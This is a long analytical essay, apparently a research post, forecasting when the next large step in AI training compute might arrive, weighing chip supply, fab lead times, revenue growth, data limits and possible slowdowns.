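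He also mentioned video as a use for the spare compute, but didn't estimate how much useful video exists. Another reader, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun, objected that methods that work well for text work poorly for video, because a frame has far more possible values than a token.

Nesov now seems less worried about data. In the comment that contains his mid-2030s forecast, he writes that AI companies saw the shortage coming years ahead and "almost certainly" prepared better methods. The published experiments make this plausible, but they used models with at most a few billion parameters, so nobody outside the companies knows how well such methods work for models thousands of times larger.

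### Competition from reinforcement learning and customers

Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers rather than large amounts of human text, so it is a natural place to put compute that pretraining can't use. For a while, it was also the better use of extra compute. By one informal estimate from late 2025, extra compute improved models about 30 times as much when companies used it for reinforcement learning as when they used it for pretraining.

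Such an advantage is unlikely to last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published in autumn 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares two ways of improving OpenAI's reasoning models: training them longer with reinforcement learning and letting them think longer about each question. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could manage increases of that size at first because they started from very little, but he expects them to become impractical soon. One reader replied that the next thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning should help at least as much as the last, because it teaches models to make good use of even longer thinking.

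Reinforcement learning may also depend on pretraining. In 2025, Nesov pointed to experiments that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. Models that had been through reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the original pretrained models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at solving problems they could already sometimes solve. The experiments used little reinforcement learning by later standards, and Nesov credits reinforcement learning with much of the progress of 2025. But if the pretrained model does limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, a company will eventually have to improve that model.

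Pretraining competes with serving customers for the same chips. At the rents Patel gave, three months of pretraining on an 18-gigawatt system would cost $45 billion or more, and the system would earn nothing in that time. Serving took only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, but its share could become much larger if models improve mainly by thinking longer, because a company pays for training once per model but for longer thinking on every request. Ord doubts that most people would pay more than about ten times today's typical $20 monthly subscription. The reader who disagreed with him about reinforcement learning expects customers to pay much more once models can finish longer and more valuable tasks.

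### Has pretraining already stalled?

Some people think pretraining is no longer worth expanding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 added to doubts inside AI companies. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, writes that the growth of pretraining compute had ended.

When a reader answered with Nesov's arguments, Ord separated three questions. The first is whether scaling laws still hold, and he accepts that a model's prediction error keeps falling predictably with more compute and data. The second is how quickly companies are adding compute. He thinks annual growth for leading models has dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold. The third is how much more useful a model becomes with each tenfold increase in compute. He thinks this has fallen too, perhaps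 because companies had already used all the books and could add only weaker material, such as Reddit comments.

As evidence, he noted that OpenAI's leading model had only about twice GPT-4's training compute by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI had quickly withdrawn GPT-4.5, which had ten times as much. xAI had used even more compute but had only about the fifth-best model.

Nesov thinks pretraining never slowed down, but its results took a long time to reach the public. From 2023 to early 2025, companies released almost no models that used much more pretraining than GPT-4 to gain ability rather than cut costs. He thinks the first to clearly do so were Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, and that they probably used only systems from 2024.

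Nesov and Ord agree more than they seem to about the second claim. Nesov puts those models' pretraining compute at 8 to 15 times GPT-4's. Over the two years and eight months between the releases, that is growth of 2.2 to 2.8 times a year, which fits Ord's "less than threefold". Nesov is describing the systems companies build, while Ord is describing the models they release, and the systems grew faster than the models' pretraining compute.

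They disagree mainly about the third claim. In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov argues that the public has seen only half a step since GPT-4, because a full step, like GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes roughly 100 times the compute. The gains from a tenfold increase should therefore have looked modest. He has a point, and GPT-4.5 was also a poor test because it never received much reinforcement learning. But the models of late 2025 don't prove him right, since they had more pretraining and more reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Models pretrained on the gigawatt systems of 2026 and later will be a much better test. If their gains are small, a company with a trillion dollars of revenue would have little reason to pretrain a model with 12 times as much compute.

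### Hardware for serving a larger model

A company also needs to be able to serve the finished model at a price customers will pay. To write each token, the chips read the active parameters from memory, and they handle many users' requests together so that the requests share this work. But different tokens need different experts, so the entire model has to stay in the memory of chips that can exchange results quickly. If it doesn't fit in one such group of chips, called a scale-up domain, the chips have to use a slower network, and replies become slower or more expensive.

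Nesov thinks this is why OpenAI kept the fairly small GPT-5 as its main model in late 2025. Most Nvidia servers then had 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of memory per scale-up domain, while Google's and Amazon's newer systems had 6 to 8. *AI in 2025* likewise attributes the absence of models with about 4 trillion parameters to serving costs and hardware, not to a failure of scaling laws. The same shortage held back reinforcement learning on large models, because that training requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts.

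One reader doubted that the limit was so strict, because the Chinese company DeepSeek serves its V3 model on groups of at least 320 GPUs spread over 40 servers. Engineers can work around small scale-up domains, at least for a model of that size. But small domains still make models slower and more expensive to serve, and the problem gets worse as models grow.

If total parameters grow in proportion to active ones, the successor to Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model of 2028 would have about 850 trillion parameters after a compute step. At 4 bits each, they would take up 425 terabytes, several times the memory of one Rubin Ultra rack. Google's Ironwood TPUs have about 50 terabytes per group of 256 chips, and Google can link up to 9,216 chips, which together have about 1,800 terabytes. Google and Anthropic, which also uses these chips, could therefore probably serve such a model earlier than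 a company that relies on Nvidia. An Nvidia customer might have to wait for a later rack design, then another year or two for enough racks to serve all its users.

The higher price per token is harder to fix with more memory. A model with 3.55 times as many active parameters does 3.55 times as much calculation per token. If hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, the cost per token takes almost four years to return to its old level. A company could avoid some of the increase by making the model sparser, since inactive parameters add little to the cost if they fit in the scale-up domain. But a sparser model needs even more text and benefits less from repeating it.

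## When could the next step arrive?

Compute could take a step of the usual size by the mid-2030s even if no company ever earned a trillion dollars a year. If the largest budget stays flat after 2028, training compute still grows about 1.4 times a year as hardware gets cheaper. Two years at the old pace multiplied compute by 12.6 (3.55 squared). On a flat budget the same rise takes

ln 12.6 / ln 1.4 = 2.53 / 0.336 ≈ 7.5 years

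Counting from 2028, that ends in 2035 or 2036. Nesov's date alone therefore adds nothing to the slowdown he had already predicted.

His condition about revenue suggests that he means something larger, because a company doesn't need a trillion dollars a year to keep its budget flat. If it spends six times as much on one system, the increase comes on top of cheaper hardware:

compute relative to 2028 = 6 × 1.4ⁿ after *n* years

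This gives about 45 times the 2028 compute by 2034 and 63 times by 2035. By the mid-2030s, a system can't match the steps of 2022–2026 in both cost and compute, although Nesov describes the next step as similar to them. A sixfold rise in spending would increase compute far more than the earlier steps did, and a 12.6-fold rise in compute would need no extra spending.

He could also mean a 12.6-fold rise that comes sooner than it would on the flat-budget trend. How much sooner depends on the starting year and on how fast price-performance improves. Starting from 2030, the end of the range he gives for the last fast-growth systems, the trend takes until 2037 or 2038, so reaching the same level in 2035 would be two or three years sooner. The rise takes 11 years if price-performance improves by a factor of only 1.26 a year, and a little over six years if the factor is 1.49.

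A sixfold rise in spending best fits the revenue condition. It means using one chip generation to build the $900 billion, 18-gigawatt system from the revenue calculation, then pretraining one model on it.

### From order to finished model

A company that wants such a system first has to convince chipmakers that it will pay. The chipmakers may not wait for a trillion dollars of revenue. Fast growth, advance payment or a rich backer could persuade them sooner, while a recent slump could make them wait longer.

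Upgrading or building the factories then takes two to five years. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and engineers then have to install and tune them. It estimates four to five years for a new fab, close to TSMC's own figure of three to five. TSMC has little empty cleanroom space, so a very large order would depend mostly on new fabs.

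Chip designers can work while the fabs are being built, but the two schedules may not match. Nvidia's Rubin chips began shipping in 2026. If a new generation keeps appearing every two years, the next ones will launch in about 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036, and most of each generation's chips will arrive one to two years after its launch. A fab that reaches full output just as a generation ends could delay the buyer by up to two years. A customer this large could probably avoid some of this delay by paying Nvidia to keep making the older design.

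Installing the chips adds little time. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in early 2025 to turn delivered hardware into a working service, and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, but a company can start building them while it waits for chips. Pretraining then takes three to nine months, followed by further training and testing. Recent models have appeared roughly a year after their hardware was ready.

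### Three cases

The table gives a date for each stage under three assumptions about when chipmakers commit to the necessary capacity. The last two rows are based on price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 every year.

| | Early case | Middle case | Late case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers commit to the capacity | 2026–2027 | 2030 | 2034 |
| The capacity is in operation | 2029–2030 | 2033–2034 | 2037–2038 |
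| Launch of the chip generation used | about 2028 | about 2032 | about 2036 |
| System complete | early 2031 | late 2034 | late 2038 |
| Model finished | late 2031 or early 2032 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Compute relative to the 2028 system | 16 times | 45 times | 170 times |
| The same on a flat budget | 2.7 times | 7.5 times | 29 times |

In the early case, chipmakers are already expanding for the whole AI market, so nobody has to place a special order. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and another 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual yearly expansion, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. The bank attributes the growth to four new N3 fabs, a rapid increase in N2 output and an earlier start for A14. It expects TSMC's capital spending to be $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028.

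Those additions come to 3.5 million wafers a year. At Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt for Rubin, they would make 64 gigawatts of chips a year if AI got them all. AI's present share of N3 output adds about 23 gigawatts, so world output of AI chips would be about 87 gigawatts a year around 2030, or 71 if a quarter of the new wafers went to phones and other products. Terafab would add to this if it met Musk's target of volume production in the second half of 2028. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Musk called that date very uncertain.

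Memory production would have to grow too, because 70 gigawatts of Rubin would need about 12 million DRAM wafers a year, three and a half times what 20 gigawatts needs. In June, SK Hynix was already quoting lead times as far out as 2028, according to Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*. EUV tools are less of a problem, since 70 gigawatts would use about a third of the tools chipmakers should own by the end of 2030.

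If the world made 70 gigawatts of AI chips a year, a company that bought a quarter of them would get 35 gigawatts in two years. An 18-gigawatt training run would take half of that. A company could plausibly buy a quarter of the chips. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they stayed equal in size, each would pass a quarter in 2029.

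Using half of those chips for one run is harder to believe, because customers would compete for them. At the 30% that Nesov assumes, the run would get 10.5 gigawatts, almost exactly what he assigns to a 2031 model. He expects that model to have 11 times the compute of the 2028 one. So a compute step of the usual size could come by 2031 without a sixfold rise in spending, partly because of newer chips and FP8.

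The buyer would also have to reserve its chips in about 2028, well before it had a trillion dollars of revenue. If Anthropic's revenue doubled every year, its run rate would be about $250 billion in mid-2028. Renting 35 gigawatts at $10 billion per gigawatt would cost $350 billion a year, or 1.4 times that revenue. But Anthropic has already taken a similar risk, since its five largest compute agreements will cost about 1.5 times its annualised third-quarter revenue each year. A draft of its prospectus lists at least $518 billion of compute commitments, and Anthropic must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Inc. Russia, citing Reuters.

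If revenue kept doubling every year, the new chips would cost about a quarter of it by early 2031. If revenue grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would reach about $400 billion by then, and the chips would cost nearly 90% of it. The early case therefore depends more on revenue growth after 2028 than on any fab that chipmakers have yet to announce.

In the middle case, rival companies and paying customers take up the capacity that opens in 2028–2030, so the buyer needs new fabs. If revenue doubled every year, OpenAI would have a run rate of about $430 billion at the start of 2030 and Anthropic about $720 billion. Either would be a credible customer for a $900 billion system, particularly if it paid partly in advance. If chipmakers committed in 2030 and needed three to four years, the chips would come from the generation launched around 2032 and the model would be ready in 2035.

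This is the case closest to Nesov's forecast. It could easily slip by a year, because TSMC says a new fab can take up to five years. But by 2032 chip designers could choose a node that had been in production for several years. 张 reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects A14, which should enter volume production in 2028, to become a larger node than N2 is now. A chip generation made on A14 would be less likely to run short of wafers than one made on the newest node.

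The late case combines slower revenue growth with cautious suppliers. If revenue grows 1.5-fold a year, it reaches a trillion dollars in 2033 or 2034. Chipmakers that waited for that milestone would open their fabs in about 2037. By then, the flat-budget trend would have produced the 12.6-fold rise, about three years before the system was complete. The sixfold increase in spending would still bring a very large jump, but the 170-fold figure is weak because it assumes ten more years of steady gains in price-performance.

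### Epoch AI's lead-time model

Epoch AI uses a different argument to estimate that a trillion dollars' worth of compute will arrive in about 2035. It argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They prefer to increase spending about tenfold, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next increase. Each round takes longer than the last because larger orders depend on slower parts of the supply chain.

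| One company's investment in compute | What takes longest | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying GPUs | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrading a fab | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | building a new fab | 4–5 years |

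Epoch AI bases its rule of one extra year per tenfold increase in compute on these estimates. It starts with OpenAI in mid-2025, which had more than $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars of compute, 67 times as much, after 5.3 years, in late 2030. Longer lead times delay that date to about 2035.

The stated rule of one extra year for each tenfold increase doesn't obviously produce a five-year delay. A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold increases, so the rule gives 2032. Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate, but adding one year for the first tenfold increase and two years per tenfold for the rest still gives only mid-2033. Five years is about the full lead time of a new fab, but part of that time already applied to the orders of 2025, so the starting trend includes it. Epoch AI also allows for a smaller effect, with lead times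 growing by eight or even four months for each tenfold increase. Its own numbers seem to fit 2032–2034 better than 2035.

Faster growth since then points to an earlier date too. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, spending would grow from the same $15 billion to a trillion dollars in spring 2029 without longer lead times, or between early 2031 and early 2032 with the two to three extra years just calculated.

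But the trillion dollars covers all of a company's compute. If the company put half of its compute into one training system, it would need about $1.8 trillion of hardware to build the $900 billion system. At growth of 2.2 times a year, another 1.8-fold increase takes nine months, plus some further lead time. The model and the middle case therefore both give roughly 2033–2035. This is some support for Nesov's date, though both rely on similar estimates for building fabs.

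The model's weakest assumption may be that investors wait for results before they order more. In 2026, AI companies signed contracts for hardware several years ahead, and part of the cloud companies' capex was for later years. Patel says Google was paying deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI recognises that better forecasts of economic returns could let investors commit sooner, and that a company can apply for permits before it has the money. It also cites xAI's first Colossus data centre, which was built in 122 days when one to two years was normal. This is good evidence that data centres can be built faster, but much weaker evidence that fabs can.

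### Why other forecasts disagree

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* simply extends existing trends. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written, with an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. If the starting point is Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, that means 5e29 FLOP, which is 25 times what Nesov expects in 2028 and more than the early case gives for 2031.

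The extrapolation and the lead-time model differ in what they assume about money and supply. The extrapolation assumes that AI companies' revenue keeps tripling every year and exceeds hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, so the investment can pay for itself. Epoch AI says that weak investor sentiment and shortages of chips or power could break the trend, and the lead-time model assumes that they will. The supply evidence from 2026 favours a slowdown, but revenue so far has been closer to the extrapolation.

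Forecasts of total supply are lower than Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year because he assumes that every EUV tool is used for AI chips. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, projects that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 373 gigawatts in 2031. It adjusts earlier work by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and forecasts that yearly growth will fall from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because the supply of EUV tools limits production.

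If the total grew 1.25-fold in 2031 and ended the year at 373 gigawatts, the world would add about 75 gigawatts that year, close to the 71–87 gigawatts that JPMorgan's wafer forecast implies. The agreement gives the estimate some support, though the two calculations share some of Patel's numbers. At 75 gigawatts a year, an 18-gigawatt system would use 12% of two years' output. Chip supply would allow such a system around 2031, provided that one company could buy enough chips and spare them from other work.

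Europe 2031 checks its forecast total against what EUV tools could produce. About 700 tools could in theory make 780–870 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, or 390–430 gigawatts if half their time went to AI. The forecast is only slightly below the lower range. Unless AI gets more than half of the tools' time or ASML delivers more tools, a trillion-dollar customer could add little to world supply before 2031.

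The original forecast, the AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* (2025), was more optimistic. It had total computing power growing 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. It multiplied growth in chip efficiency (1.35) by growth in chip production (1.65), the same rates a reader had used in reply to Nesov's 2025 post. The forecast was roughly on course in late 2025, since Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. Europe 2031 attributes a figure of 435 gigawatts by 2030 to the group's 2025 work and says it now looks high.

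Part of the disagreement is about units. Gigawatts don't reflect improvements in the chips, so supply can grow slowly in gigawatts but still quickly in FLOP/s. Juniewicz and You (2026) find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect the gap between Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. The slowdown that Europe 2031 expects from the shortage of EUV tools isn't yet visible in sales.

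Worldwide forecasts are also a poor guide to one company's growth while that company is gaining share. Epoch AI calculates that once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep quadrupling theirs every year only if global capex more than doubled every year. Capex would have to rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, since constant spending would still add hardware each year and chips would keep improving.

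### AI that speeds up the factories

AI could shorten several of these stages. Designing an accelerator is largely computer work, and so is much of the work of finding the defects that lower a fab's yield. If better tools halved the one to two years that TSMC needs to bring a fab to full output, the next step would arrive six to twelve months earlier in the middle case. Faster chip design would help less, because designers can already work while the fab is under construction.

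Pouring concrete, delivering machines and making mirrors for EUV tools would be harder to speed up. Epoch AI mentions construction robots and AI systems that plan projects better, but it calls these possibilities very speculative and still expects lead times to slow the growth of compute. In the early case, the robots and planning systems would arrive too late to matter much, because the fabs of 2027 and 2028 are already under construction.

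Very capable AI systems could have a much larger effect on the late case. AI good enough to cut years from building a fab would also be worth a great deal to other industries, so its owner would probably reach a trillion dollars of revenue sooner. Both the order and the factories would then come earlier. A world with very capable AI in the early 2030s but a step as late as 2039 is therefore unlikely, unless governments or companies choose to wait.

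### A fall in investment

Goldman Sachs estimates that global AI investment will total about $1 trillion in 2026, more than half of the $1.8 trillion total since 2022. The bank says that when this growth will slow is a key source of uncertainty. The research firm Gartner warns that up to $3.5 trillion of AI investment could lose much of its value by 2030, and expects 80% of the independent companies that rent out AI chips to merge or sell themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*.

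Gartner's chief forecaster, John Lovelock, says the world has more compute than demand. This seems to contradict Wei, who told shareholders in June that TSMC would need a long time to meet demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) also seems to contradict Lovelock, finding that demand for tokens is apparently growing much faster than supply. Lovelock objects that AI companies give away much of their output in free services. He may be right that demand would be smaller than the shortage suggests if prices covered the full cost.

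A slump in 2027 or 2028 would probably not stop the fabs already under construction, but it could remove the customer that would combine their output into one giant system. The effect on later fabs would last longer. Memory makers built no new fabs for three to four years after their slump in 2023. A similar gap starting in 2028 would delay the next decisions to build until 2031 or 2032 and full output until about 2034–2037, between the middle and late cases.

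The slump would also leave spare capacity. TSMC could fill a half-empty fab with AI chips much faster than it could build another, so if demand recovered quickly, the slump might delay the next step by only a year or two. A long slump would cause a longer delay, because chipmakers would cancel machine orders and ASML's suppliers would stop training new specialists.

### Taiwan, helium and rare earths

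None of the three cases would hold if Taiwan's fabs were lost. Patel estimates that the world could then add only 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI compute a year, using chips made by Intel and Samsung, instead of hundreds by the end of the decade. At 20 gigawatts a year, a company that bought a quarter of the chips and used half of them for one system would need more than seven years to collect 18 gigawatts, far longer than any chip generation stays in production.

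Even if TSMC's engineers were flown out during a blockade, Patel said, they would still have to rebuild decades of capacity elsewhere, and the machines for new fabs contain chips made in Taiwan. The next step would then be delayed until other countries had replaced a large part of that capacity, probably into the 2040s if they started rebuilding only after the loss. Fabs that TSMC finishes in Arizona and Japan beforehand would shorten the delay.

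Shortages of materials have been much milder so far. Disruption in the Strait of Hormuz reduced supplies of chemicals that chipmakers need, and TSMC had been watching its helium supply since March 2026, according to Financial Express. Even so, TSMC's dollar revenue rose 16% from the second quarter to the third, which makes a large loss of output unlikely. Observer reports that TSMC has begun early talks with equipment makers about using fewer rare-earth parts in case China restricts exports.

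A shortage that cut world chip output by a tenth for two years would delay an 18-gigawatt system by only two or three months if the buyer kept its share. The delay could be much longer if the shortage stopped the supply of one essential part, such as a component of EUV tools, because the industry can't finish a fab without those tools.

### A deliberate slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and outside review of his company's systems. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco writes that better models and wider adoption are the two main sources of demand for compute, and that a slowdown would threaten the first. But it expects the effect on investment to be brief and doubts that AI companies are serious about slowing down.

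Matt Murphy, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, goes further and says that the economics of AI companies would not change even if models improved 20–30% more slowly. According to Inc. Russia, his reasoning is that today's models are already useful and customers want more of them than the available chips can provide. Murphy led Menlo's investment in Anthropic, so he has an interest in this being true. His argument is plausible for a year or two, but over a longer period, revenue of a trillion dollars a year probably requires much better models than those of 2026.

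If adoption kept demand high, factories would keep making chips during a pause in large training runs. Companies would use the new chips to serve customers, and when the pause ended, one of them could assign a large part of its newest hardware to a single run. The pause would delay the next step by at most its own length, and perhaps by less if the chips would not have been ready anyway. A two-year pause would hardly affect the middle case if it began in 2027, but it would delay the early case by almost two years if it began in 2031.

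A pause that also cut revenue would delay the next step further, since chipmakers would get fewer orders and might postpone the fabs needed in the 2030s. Governments could delay the step more directly by limiting the size of training runs by law. Companies would then have to wait for the limit to change, regardless of their revenue or the supply of chips.
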